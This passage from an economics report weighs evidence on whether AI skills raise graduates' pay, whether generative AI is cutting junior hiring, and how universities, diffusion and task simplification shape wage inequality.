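without AI skills: 0.2 × $80,000 + 0.8 × $50,000 = $56,000

Advertised pay is 21% higher for jobs that ask for AI skills, although no firm pays more for the skills themselves. Researchers can adjust for occupation and industry, but not for everything that makes some employers pay more. Many advertisements that mention AI are also for people who can build it. *Returns to AI skills* (Hellsten, 2024) found a larger premium for developers than for users, and part of the premium came from hiring into high-wage industries. Workers who moved into roles requiring AI skills got no additional rise in earnings.

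Economists had the same argument about computers. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, found that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than otherwise similar workers. The working paper behind it, Krueger (1991), shows that the estimate depends on which differences between workers are taken into account. Computer users earned 38% more on average in 1989, but 21% more after adjusting for education, experience, sex and other traits, 14% after also adjusting for detailed occupation, and 11% after adding industry.

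Krueger tentatively concluded that computer skills did raise pay, partly because the premium for computer users did not fall as the share of workers using computers rose from about 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989. If employers had given computers to their best workers first, the later users should have been less able on average, and the premium should have shrunk. But email carried the highest premium of any computer task. Krueger thought this probably reflected its use by senior executives, whose high pay had other causes.

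In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), DiNardo and Pischke tested this reasoning using three large German surveys. They found a wage premium for using computers much like the American one. They also found large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils, and for sitting down at work. Almost every worker can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for that skill. People who use pencils at work tend to have better-paid jobs for other reasons, and the same could be true of people who use computers.

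This showed that comparing computer users with non-users could not establish the value of computer skills, though the skills may still have had value. *Computers and the Wage Structure* adds that Krueger's estimate would make learning to use a computer at work worth as much as two more years of schooling, which seems unlikely.

Danish pay records show that chatbot users who earn more than other workers already did so before ChatGPT existed, so the pay gap is not good evidence that AI skills raise pay. A university that uses wage figures from job advertisements to promote its AI module is therefore promising students higher pay than the figures can support.

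### Following courses into pay records

Xu (2026) found a better way to estimate what a course is worth in *Does Coursework Matter?* She collected descriptions of about 240,000 courses, mostly for third- and fourth-year students, at 27 public universities in Texas. She asked GPT-4 ten times whether each course taught quantitative skills, and ten times whether it taught writing. A course counted as teaching a skill if at least six of the ten answers were yes. Four undergraduates labelled 800 of the courses by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of them for quantitative skills and 82% for writing.

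Xu linked the courses to the records of 239,577 graduates and their earnings up to five years later. Students who choose quantitative courses may be more ambitious, so comparing them with their classmates could overstate how much the courses raise earnings. Xu instead used changes in the courses each department offered. If a professor who teaches statistics goes on leave, that year's students have fewer quantitative courses to choose from than students in the same programme a year earlier, whatever their ambitions.

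The estimate comes from dividing one effect by another:

effect of courses taken on pay = effect of courses offered on pay / effect of courses offered on courses taken

When the share of quantitative courses on offer rose by one standard deviation (SD), the share graduates took rose by about 0.1 SD and their earnings rose by about 0.5%. Before rounding, this implies that taking a one-SD larger share of quantitative courses raised earnings by about 5.5%. That increase is about five courses, so each extra quantitative course raised earnings by about 1.1%, or $150 a quarter. Extra writing courses had no detectable effect.

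Taking one standard deviation more quantitative coursework raised earnings by 9.8% for Black and Hispanic students and 4% for white students. The gain was 10.6% for students in less quantitative subjects, such as communication, and only 1.9% for those in more quantitative ones. If AI courses worked the same way, they might raise earnings most for students in fields that now teach little AI, though nobody has shown that they do.

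To apply the method to AI, researchers would label each course since 2022 as teaching students to use AI, teaching them to build it, or banning it. They would need full syllabi, because an AI exercise may appear only in an assignment. Even for writing, labels based on Xu's short descriptions matched those based on full syllabi only 86% of the time. Researchers would then compare graduates who had more AI courses available with graduates of the same programme who had fewer.

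Few students take any one optional course, so adding one quantitative course raised a programme's average earnings by only about 0.05%. If an AI elective had a similar return, its effect on average earnings would be almost impossible to detect. A new compulsory module would be a much better test, because researchers could compare a year in which nearly everyone took it with the year before, when nobody did.

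The other difficulty is that many AI courses began just as AI was changing the jobs that graduates apply for and entry-level hiring was falling. If computer science departments added AI courses first and their graduates then struggled to find work, the courses could look harmful when the weak job market was the cause. This is another reason to compare departments in the same field that added AI courses at different times.

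### What would settle the question

A new correspondence study could show whether real employers now respond to AI skills. It would send one application to each vacancy and choose at random between four versions: no mention of AI, self-taught skills, an employer's course and a university module. Names, letters and work histories would rotate between the versions, so that no version belonged to particular people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in interviews from 10% to 13%, each version would need about

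(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² = 1,769 applications

or about 7,100 for all four. Comparing the versions separately for applicants with and without degrees would take twice as many.

Interview offers don't show what graduates go on to earn, so researchers would also need to follow real students. A university with more applicants than places on an AI module could fill the places by lottery. It could then give a random half of those who passed a certificate immediately, and the rest a year later. Tax records would show what all the applicants earned during that year. If the students still waiting for a certificate earned more than those who lost the lottery, employers would probably be rewarding what the module taught. If students with a certificate earned even more, the difference would show what the certificate itself was worth. That might be an underestimate, because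 students without a certificate could still mention the module on their CVs.

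## First jobs by university and field of study

AI skills help graduates only if there are jobs that use them. In the United States, junior employment at firms that have adopted generative AI has fallen relative to other firms. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI, and universities need to know the cause to decide what to teach.

### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to follow about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. The May 2026 version covers 2015 to early 2025. The data supplier grades every job on seven levels of seniority, and Hosseini and Lichtinger counted the lowest two as junior.

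No register lists the firms that use AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger identified them from job advertisements for staff to build generative AI into a firm's work. They searched almost 200 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found about 603,000 matches. A language model picked out about 132,000 that were for such a role. The researchers counted any firm that had posted at least one of these as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters made up less than 4% of all the firms, but they were large and had about 16% of the jobs.

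The next step was to compare how employment changed at adopters and at other firms after the end of 2022. These numbers are invented:

| | Adopters | Other firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | −6% | +3% | −9 points |
| Seniors | +5% | +5% | 0 points |

As in the Danish study, this comparison assumes that junior employment would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups, as it did in the real data from 2015 to 2022. But adopters might have had a bad year for some other reason. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also subtracted the difference for seniors, since a bad year for the whole firm would lower both junior and senior employment and cancel out. They also allowed for trends among juniors in each industry, such as technology firms cutting back after hiring too many beginners in the pandemic. With or without these adjustments, junior employment at adopters was about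 9% lower after six quarters.

This method counts a firm as an adopter from the start, even if it first advertised for AI staff in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also aligned firms by the date of their first such advertisement. In the two years before that date, junior employment at adopting firms did not clearly differ from that at other firms. It began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after two years.

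The main change at adopters was in hiring. Each hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter, while about 1.1 fewer left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this drop as about 80% of the earlier average, but that average covers all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as other firms. Adopters hired roughly 30 people per quarter, about half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 25% of their junior hiring. Because the drop was in hiring, Hannah, who already has a job, is safer than students a year or two behind her.

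The overall decline began in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release and before most adopters had advertised for AI staff. AI is unlikely to have taken over much junior work by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, though their data cannot test this directly. If firms overestimated AI, some of the hiring could return.

The study also can't show how many junior jobs the economy lost. If a graduate whom an adopter would have hired joins another firm instead, the hiring gap between the two firms widens even though the graduate still has a job.

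### Graduates of middle-ranked universities

Juniors from mid-ranking universities like Hannah's saw the steepest declines. Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model, GPT-4o mini, rate each junior's university from 1 to 5, then repeated their comparison of adopters with other firms within each tier.

| Tier | Universities | Average predicted salary, 2022 | AI exposure of juniors' jobs | Relative fall at adopters |
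|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ivy League and global elite | $86,000 | 0.52 | Among the smallest |
| 2 | Highly respected internationally | $71,000 | 0.46 | Significant |
| 3 | Strong nationally or regionally | $64,000 | 0.43 | Largest |
| 4 | Lower-tier but standard | $60,000 | 0.41 | Significant |
| 5 | Minimally selective or unaccredited | $52,000 | 0.39 | Among the smallest |

Exposure is a score for how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up. Graduates of the lowest tier have the least exposed jobs, which may partly explain why they lost less than those in the middle tiers. But graduates of elite universities have the most exposed jobs and also lost less than the middle tiers, so exposure can't explain the results in the top half of the table.

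Pay could help explain why graduates of the top and bottom tiers fared better than those in the middle. Firms may hire elite graduates for harder problems or as future managers, and keep graduates of the lowest tier because replacing them saves little. Replacing graduates in the middle would save more, and firms would have less reason to keep them. This explanation fits the salary column, but Hosseini and Lichtinger did not test it. They also didn't compare people doing the same job at the same firm. Elite graduates may have fared better because they work for banks and consultancies that kept hiring for other reasons.

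Elite universities might also have taught their students to use AI better. But the data include no measure of AI teaching, and such teaching would not explain the lowest tier's small losses.

The result deserves less weight than the overall decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger now report it in an appendix, where they do not test whether the differences between tiers could be due to chance. A language model rated each university's prestige, and LinkedIn probably misses more graduates of the lowest tier than of the highest. If the pattern is real, adoption has widened the gap between graduates of elite and middle-ranked universities but narrowed the gap between graduates of middle-ranked and lower-ranked ones, so a more prestigious university does not always protect its graduates better.

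### Fields whose skills AI can imitate

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the job market for skills such as programming and writing had weakened before chatbots could have caused this. The finding is relevant to students who might avoid these subjects because AI can do both.

Researchers used American unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of workers in each group of occupations claiming benefits. The risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in jobs highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 and 2024. The risk rose most in computing and mathematical occupations, but levelled off after ChatGPT's release. It did rise later for those occupations in a few states, including California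 and Washington, so AI may have contributed there.

New graduates' LinkedIn profiles show similar timing. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. Graduates who went into exposed jobs used to find work faster than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they took longer, which fits AI better as an explanation. However, searches also lengthened for graduates entering well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a wider slump in professional hiring.

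Unemployment rates by major alone can't show why unemployment changed. A rise among computer science graduates could come from AI, from the end of the pandemic hiring boom, or from the number of students who chose the subject while it was booming.

Frank and colleagues matched graduates to 3 million course syllabi by university, field and year. They then estimated how many tasks that AI can help with, such as writing or coding, each programme covered. After ChatGPT's release, graduates who had studied more of these tasks did slightly better, with higher estimated pay and shorter job searches. This suggests that AI had not made these skills worthless.

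The differences are tiny. One standard deviation more of this teaching went with a job search 0.025 standard deviations shorter. Frank and colleagues counted only first jobs that graduates found within three years, so the standard deviation can't be more than 18 months:

0.025 × 18 months = 0.45 months

The search was therefore shorter by two weeks at most. The pay result is even less certain, because the salaries are estimates based on details such as job title and employer. The results are a good reason to keep essays and programming in a degree. But the syllabi date from before 2020, so the results don't show whether learning to use AI helps graduates, and they are not evidence for adding an AI module.

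### AI, remote work or a weak job market

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, give the best-known evidence that AI may be hurting young workers. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would have been had it kept pace, young people's employment in exposed jobs was down by

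1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 19%

The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, so someone of Carl's age in an exposed job has fared much like his peers in less exposed ones. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, with no rise in departures, as at the AI adopters Hosseini and Lichtinger studied. Base pay hardly changed. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI and held up where they mostly use AI to help with their own work, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

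Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they are describing a pattern and have not proved its cause. Young people's employment grew 18 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points. Perhaps something other than AI has damaged the job market for graduates, such as the pandemic's disruption of their education. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

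ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll records but only about 2 points in a large national survey, and that 2-point gap could be due to chance.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the claim that AI caused the decline. One alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged, though that measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Another is the end of the pandemic boom in exposed jobs, but by November 2022 these jobs had already returned to roughly their 2018–2019 position relative to others, and that position has kept falling since.

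Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the jobs most exposed to AI, such as financial analyst, are largely the ones people can do from home. Remote work could put firms off hiring juniors because juniors are harder to supervise from a distance and learn less from colleagues they seldom meet.

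When AI and remote work are considered separately, occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one saw the share of juniors among new hires fall by about 5 percentage points more by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had offered remote work in their 2021 and 2022 job advertisements also later hired a smaller share of juniors. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

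Brynjolfsson and colleagues did a similar calculation with the payroll data and still found that exposure to AI predicted less junior hiring. Adjusting for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to about 15 points. Young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Lambert and Schindler mainly to the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and judged who was junior by position and work history, while the payroll records give each worker's age.

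Hosseini and Lichtinger partly avoid the problem by identifying firms that adopted AI instead of jobs that AI might affect. But more than half of their adopters are in professional services or information, where remote work is common. Subtracting the change for seniors doesn't remove the effect of remote work, since it would hurt juniors in particular. The timing gives some support to AI as the cause, because remote work was widespread by 2021, yet junior employment at adopters kept pace with other firms until the end of 2022. However, Lambert and Schindler think late 2022 may be too soon for AI to have changed hiring.

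### France and Canada

Young people in France face a similar hiring slump. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, report that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer permanent contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms, so the change has so far mostly affected who gets hired. The French evidence doesn't settle the question of remote work, because the jobs people can do remotely are the easiest to automate there too, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

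Canadian researchers are more doubtful about AI's role. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. They warn that some of the trends began before AI was widely available, and later ones may reflect the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

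The Bank of Canada finds that the risk of unemployment has risen in jobs highly exposed to AI compared with other jobs, mostly because unemployed people have more trouble getting hired into these jobs. But it finds that the rise began in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

Growth in total employment is consistent with the American findings, because total employment in exposed jobs also grew in the United States while young people's employment in them fell. The evidence that young people find it harder to get into office work is strong. AI has probably contributed to this in the United States, since the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is largest where people hand whole tasks to AI, but how much it has contributed is uncertain.

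### What a university should teach

If AI is taking over the tasks that firms used to give juniors, an AI module might get Hannah hired ahead of another graduate, but it wouldn't bring back the lost jobs. Her university would do better to prepare students for work that firms used to give people in their second or third year. At an insurer, that might mean deciding which complaints a person must handle and taking responsibility for the result. Long work placements would help most, because students would start their first jobs with experience that a chatbot can't supply.

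Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from formal teaching, while experienced workers did better in those that rely on knowledge from practice. But the result for young people is no longer statistically significant once they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Work placements also depend on employers, and the firms that have stopped hiring juniors may not want interns either.

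An AI module would do much less for graduates if remote work is the main cause. Placements would still help if students spent them in an office with experienced colleagues. Universities could also have students practise asking for feedback from a supervisor they rarely meet, and careers advisers could direct students to employers that train new staff in person. Lambert and Schindler find this explanation more hopeful, because firms can learn to manage remote juniors better.

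If hiring fell because of high interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom, or firms overestimating AI, it should recover regardless of what universities teach. A university that had closed its programming degree in the meantime would have made a serious mistake. Until the cause is clearer, adding placements and AI exercises to existing degrees is safer than abandoning subjects that AI seems to threaten.

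### Evidence that would separate the causes

To separate AI from remote work, researchers need firms that have one without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that juniors' share of new hires changed like this between 2021 and 2026:

| | Did not adopt AI | Adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work in the office | −1 point | −3 points |
| Staff work remotely | −5 points | −7 points |

Adopting AI would account for 2 points and remote work for 4. Firms still choose whether to adopt either, so a better test would be to follow firms that order staff back to the office. If remote work was the cause, those firms should start hiring juniors again even if they keep using AI. To test the effect of AI, a company with many branches could introduce a new tool in a random half of them and count how many juniors each branch hired over the next two years. Asking managers beforehand what they expected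 the tool to do would show whether they were reacting to its results or to their forecasts.

To explain the losses among graduates of middle-ranked universities, researchers would need employers' application records. They could then compare graduates of different universities who applied for the same junior jobs before and after the employer adopted AI. If applicants from middle-ranked universities had the largest fall in their chances, employers had changed whom they preferred. If everyone's chances fell equally, graduates of middle-ranked universities had probably been applying for more of the jobs that disappeared. Researchers could also test whether AI modules protected anyone by recording who had taken one and in which subject.

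## What the choice of channel means for the wider economy

When a university teaches AI skills to its students, those skills reach the wider economy only as the students graduate. The choice of channel therefore affects both how quickly AI skills spread through a country and who gains from them.

### How long first degrees would take to reach half of all workers

American institutions awarded about 2.0 million bachelor's degrees in 2021–22, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour force at about 168 million people in 2024. If every new graduate could use AI well and joined the labour force, the trained share would grow each year by

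2.0 million / 168 million = 1.2%

Reaching half of all workers would take

84 million / 2.0 million = 42 years

In practice, trained graduates might never make up half the labour force. If 85% of graduates are in the labour force at any time, each class adds only 1.7 million workers, and it would take 49 years to reach half. But someone who graduates at 22 and retires at 65 works for 43 years, so the number of trained workers would level off at about 73 million, or 44% of the labour force. Counting two-year associate degrees would raise the total, though many people who earn one go on to a bachelor's degree and so are already counted.

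AI has spread through the workforce much faster than new graduates have entered it. Students who finished a four-year degree in 2026 were in their first term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Only three classes had graduated in between, about 6 million people or less than 4% of the workforce. If all of them used AI at work, they made up at most one user in twelve.

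A student who starts in 2026 will typically graduate around 2030, when the tools taught in a first-year course will probably be long out of date. Universities can shorten the time between the course and the job by teaching final-year students first, and they can focus on skills that should last, such as checking an answer against a source.

### Education and the speed of adoption

University education may also affect how fast AI spreads among people who graduated long before it existed. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps argued in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966) that education helps people to follow and judge new technology, so educated people adopt it sooner. In their example, better-educated farmers could tell early which new methods would be profitable, while other farmers sensibly waited to see the results.

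In one version of their model, the technology people use catches up with the best available at a speed that depends on education:

growth of technology in use = speed of adoption × (best technology − technology in use) / technology in use

If the best technology improves at a steady rate, the technology in use eventually improves at the same rate but stays behind by a constant proportion:

gap = rate of improvement / speed of adoption

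Suppose the best technology improves by 10% a year and the speed of adoption is 0.2. The gap is then 0.5, so people work at 1 / 1.5 = 67% of what is possible. If better education doubles the speed to 0.4, they work at 80%, a gain of a fifth. If technology improved by only 2% a year, the same education would raise the figure from 91% to 95%. Education is therefore worth most when technology changes quickly, and the case for universities now seems strong.

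Nelson and Phelps were writing about general education, not training in a particular tool. In their model, regions or firms with less access to education stay behind permanently, though the gap doesn't keep growing. American graduates use AI at work much more than non-graduates, but education explains little of who uses it among people doing the same task. A chatbot that takes requests in plain language may also need less education to adopt than a new farming method did.

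### The race between education and technology

Faster adoption makes a country richer, but it doesn't determine how much more graduates earn than other workers. In the 1970s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the graduate wage premium as the outcome of a race between new technology, which raises demand for graduates, and universities, which raise the supply. The premium grows when demand rises faster than supply, and shrinks when supply rises faster.

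In the usual version of this account, the result depends on how easily employers can replace graduates with other workers, measured by a number called the elasticity of substitution:

change in premium = [(elasticity − 1) × rise in graduates' relative productivity − rise in their relative numbers] / elasticity

In 1992, Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated that the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers in the United States was about 1.4. At that value, a university course that made every graduate 2% more productive would raise the graduate wage premium by only about 0.6%, because the extra output would lower the price of what graduates produce. A 2% rise in the number of graduates relative to other workers would lower the premium by about 1.4%. On this estimate, a country that wants a smaller pay gap between graduates and other workers should worry more about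 how many people get to university than about whether an AI module gives them a further advantage.

O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026), in *Working in an Immaterial World*, tested the account on industries in the United States, Britain, Germany, Spain, Finland, France, Italy and the Netherlands between 1995 and 2019. The premium fell in most countries and industries. The decline began in the early 2000s, before the financial crisis, and sped up after 2005. The main reason was the growing supply of graduates, a result that held across different methods, periods and industries.

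Industries that invested more in computing and communications still paid graduates a larger premium, but this no longer made up for the growth in the number of graduates. O'Mahony and colleagues also separated industries that create AI, identified by their share of AI patents, from those that only use it. The link between technology and the premium was stronger in the industries that create AI, and it strengthened after 2005. Graduates may therefore have gained more from building AI than from using it.

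These figures end before ChatGPT's release and count degrees without measuring what students learned. The race account treats all graduates alike, so it can't show whether better AI teaching at selective universities would widen the gap among them. The 0.6% increase in the graduate premium would disappear if employers raised non-graduates' productivity by 2%, as the university course did for graduates.

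### Training many people or a few leaders

For a country as a whole, the number of people who can apply a technology may matter more than what each of them earns. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain most from general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity or AI, by spreading them widely rather than by inventing them first or dominating one new industry. Spreading them takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a sawmill or a bank.

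He bases this on three historical cases. In the first Industrial Revolution, Britain spread machinery through its economy, helped by many practical mechanics, while France put more effort into elite engineering schools. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised production more widely, and its colleges trained many mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chips, but the United States used computers in more of its economy and had a much broader system for training software engineers.

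These cases support wide training more than any one channel. Many British mechanics learned through apprenticeships and, later, evening classes, which are closer to employer training and self-teaching than to a degree. Universities mattered more in the two American cases. Ding's argument is also mainly about engineers, not people like Hannah and Carl. It applies best to whoever connects a chatbot to the insurer's complaints system so that Hannah can use it.

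Three cases are too few to separate the effect of skills from the effects of everything else that differed between the countries. The United States had a huge home market and plenty of natural resources, and Japan had a financial crash. American colleges may also have trained more engineers because firms were already hiring them, in which case the spread of the technology caused the training.

AI may also differ from the earlier technologies, which took decades to spread and so gave colleges time to respond. If AI needs fewer engineers to adapt it, a shortage of them will hold a country back less. And if the best AI helps its owners build better AI, leading in AI could be worth more than leading in steam engines was. Ding compares countries, so his argument doesn't show who gains within them. But it does imply that a country that taught AI well only at its elite universities would repeat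 France's mistake.

### When AI makes hard tasks easier

In all these accounts, technology rewards people who have the skills to use it. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) built a model of the American labour market in which technology can also make skills less necessary. They estimated it from the test scores, jobs and wages of people whom a national survey has followed since 1979. Workers in the model have five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Each year they choose an occupation based on what it pays and what it will teach them.

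Althoff and Reichardt asked language models how AI would change each of 19,530 work tasks. They allowed for three kinds of change: automation, in which AI does the task without a person; augmentation, in which everyone does it faster by the same proportion; and simplification, in which it requires less skill.

Simplification drives the model's result because it helps people more the further they fall short of what a task requires. For a single skill, rated from 1 to 7, the estimated effect of a shortfall is

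productivity = e^(−0.044 × shortfall²)

where e is about 2.718 and 100% is the productivity of someone who meets the requirement. The table shows what happens when AI makes a task one step easier:

| Steps short of the requirement | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

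This narrows pay gaps in two ways. People who struggle in an occupation catch up with their colleagues, and people from outside can now compete for the job, which holds down the wages of those already in it. If Carl writes poorly but AI makes it easier for him to answer complaints, he can apply for work like Hannah's.

In a scenario where AI progresses moderately, average wages rise by 28% and the 90-10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24%. A ratio of 5 would become 3.8. The ratio falls by 13% if AI progresses slowly and by 33% if it progresses rapidly. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

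Average wages grow because of augmentation, which adds 22%, and automation, which adds 8%. Simplification lowers them by about 3%. In the model, people learn by doing tasks that are somewhat too hard for them. Easier tasks teach them less, so the average worker ends up less skilled.

The exact figures deserve little weight because they differ between versions. A November 2025 draft of Althoff and Reichardt (2025) put the rise in average wages at 24%, and a CESifo working paper version from early 2026 put it at 21%. In all versions, AI narrows inequality because of simplification. Job advertisements offer some outside support for that mechanism. Since 2022, they have required less specialised expertise in the occupations where the model predicts more simplification, and there was no such trend before.

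But the estimates of what AI can do came from language models. The economic model also has no unemployment, so it can't reproduce the fall in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI, and it covers only wages. Carl and Hannah both work in office support, where total pay falls in the moderate scenario, and the model assumes that people who leave these jobs find others.

### What falling returns to skill mean for students

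If AI lets less skilled people do skilled work, being skilled pays less. In the June 2026 version of Althoff and Reichardt's paper, verbal skills lose more value than manual and mathematical skills, but in the November draft the return to mathematical skill rose. Althoff and Reichardt also matched skills to university subjects and found that engineering, mechanics and architecture gain value relative to law, political science and philosophy.

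Returns to the top subjects rise by a little over 1.5 percentage points relative to other subjects. That is small next to the uncertainty about what AI will be able to do by 2030, so it isn't a good reason for a student to choose one of them. Even with a lower return to skill, more skilled people earn more than less skilled people in the model, and most of them earn more than they would without AI.

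SIEPR's *Study*, a summary from Stanford University's economic policy institute, also predicts that fewer people will invest in advanced degrees. That would be a natural response to lower returns, but the model doesn't predict it. Workers enter the model at 25 with skills they already have, and Althoff and Reichardt leave the choice of education to future research. If fewer people did pursue advanced degrees, skilled workers would become scarcer, and the race account implies that their pay would recover somewhat.

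Nelson and Phelps concluded nearly the opposite, that education becomes more valuable as technology changes faster. Both could be right, because AI may reduce the skill needed to do a task once a workplace has adopted it, while people still need education to see what to use it for and to notice when it has failed. Hannah's degree might then help her less with drafting a reply and more with deciding how her office should use AI.

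### What happens when adopting AI has a cost

In the main version of the model, every worker uses AI and needs no training to do so. Althoff and Reichardt therefore added a cost of adoption, covering time, training and reorganisation. They measured it as a share of each worker's output and inferred its size from 2024 American surveys of who used AI. It was 28% for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22% for those who learn fastest.

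An employer adopts AI for a worker only if the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose, with an invented gain, that AI would raise anyone's output by 30%, and ignore what it costs to automate tasks:

slowest learners: 1.30 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.94

fastest learners: 1.30 × (1 − 0.22) = 1.01

The employer gives AI to the fast learners but not the slow ones, although both groups would have gained equally from it. If a course lowered the slow learners' cost from 28% to 20%, their figure would rise to 1.04 and they would get AI too.

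With these costs, average wages rise by 0.3% instead of 28%, and the 90-10 ratio falls by 15% instead of 24%. Cheaper adoption could therefore be very valuable, whichever channel provides it. But the 0.3% is probably too low, because the surveys are two years old and an employer's ban on AI would look the same in them as a high training cost. The model also applies the cost for as long as someone uses AI, whereas much of the cost of a course is paid only once.

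Unequal access to training would lower costs for only some people. Althoff and Reichardt tried halving and doubling the differences in cost between slow and fast learners, and the results were similar. So in their model, AI would still narrow the wage gap even if the training system were moderately unfair. But Carl's manager could still decide that training him isn't worth the trouble, and that wouldn't show up in the 90-10 ratio.

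### Lower barriers with the opposite result

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, also modelled AI as making jobs easier to enter, but found that inequality between occupations rises overall. In their main model, workers can do any job that requires no more expertise than they have. AI lowers the expertise required by taking over some tasks and making others easier. In the average occupation, it raises the share of the workforce that qualifies by 11 percentage points and saves about 17% of working time. The time savings are larger in jobs that need more expertise.

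The table shows how far each effect moves inequality. The ratios come from converting the published wage distributions, in which each worker has the average wage of their occupation:

| | 90-10 ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.17 | |
| Lower entry barriers only | 2.90 | −9% |
| Higher productivity only | 3.88 | +22% |
| Both | 3.46 | +9% |

Lower barriers hold down pay most in jobs with middle and upper-middle pay. They have little effect on pay in the highest-paid jobs, because hardly anyone is close to qualifying for them. For example, AI can help with about the same share of tasks for university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers, but nearly 30% of the workforce would newly qualify as teaching assistants and almost nobody would newly qualify as aerospace engineers.

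Hosseini and Lichtinger point to two differences between their model and Althoff and Reichardt's. Their own model leaves out pay differences within an occupation, which simplification also narrows. In their model, AI also raises productivity more in well-paid occupations than in others, while Althoff and Reichardt find roughly equal gains.

A third difference probably matters too. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that customers switch easily between what different occupations produce, with an elasticity of 5, whereas Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57. When an occupation becomes more productive, the price of its work falls, and it falls further if customers don't switch. If productivity rises 10% more in one occupation than elsewhere and nobody changes jobs, its relative pay rises by about

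10% × (1 − 1/5) = 8%

in one model and

10% × (1 − 1/1.57) = 3.6%

in the other. The same AI can therefore widen inequality much more in the first model, and disagreement about this number has nothing to do with AI or training.

Hosseini and Lichtinger don't model adoption. They assume that everyone in an occupation gets its productivity gain and that everyone who newly qualifies can apply. But in practice, someone who qualifies on paper but can't get the training or the tool isn't really a competitor. In the extreme case where nobody could take advantage of lower barriers, only the productivity effect would remain, and the ratio would rise by 22% instead of 9%. Employers could unintentionally produce part of this result by asking for degrees the work no longer needs.

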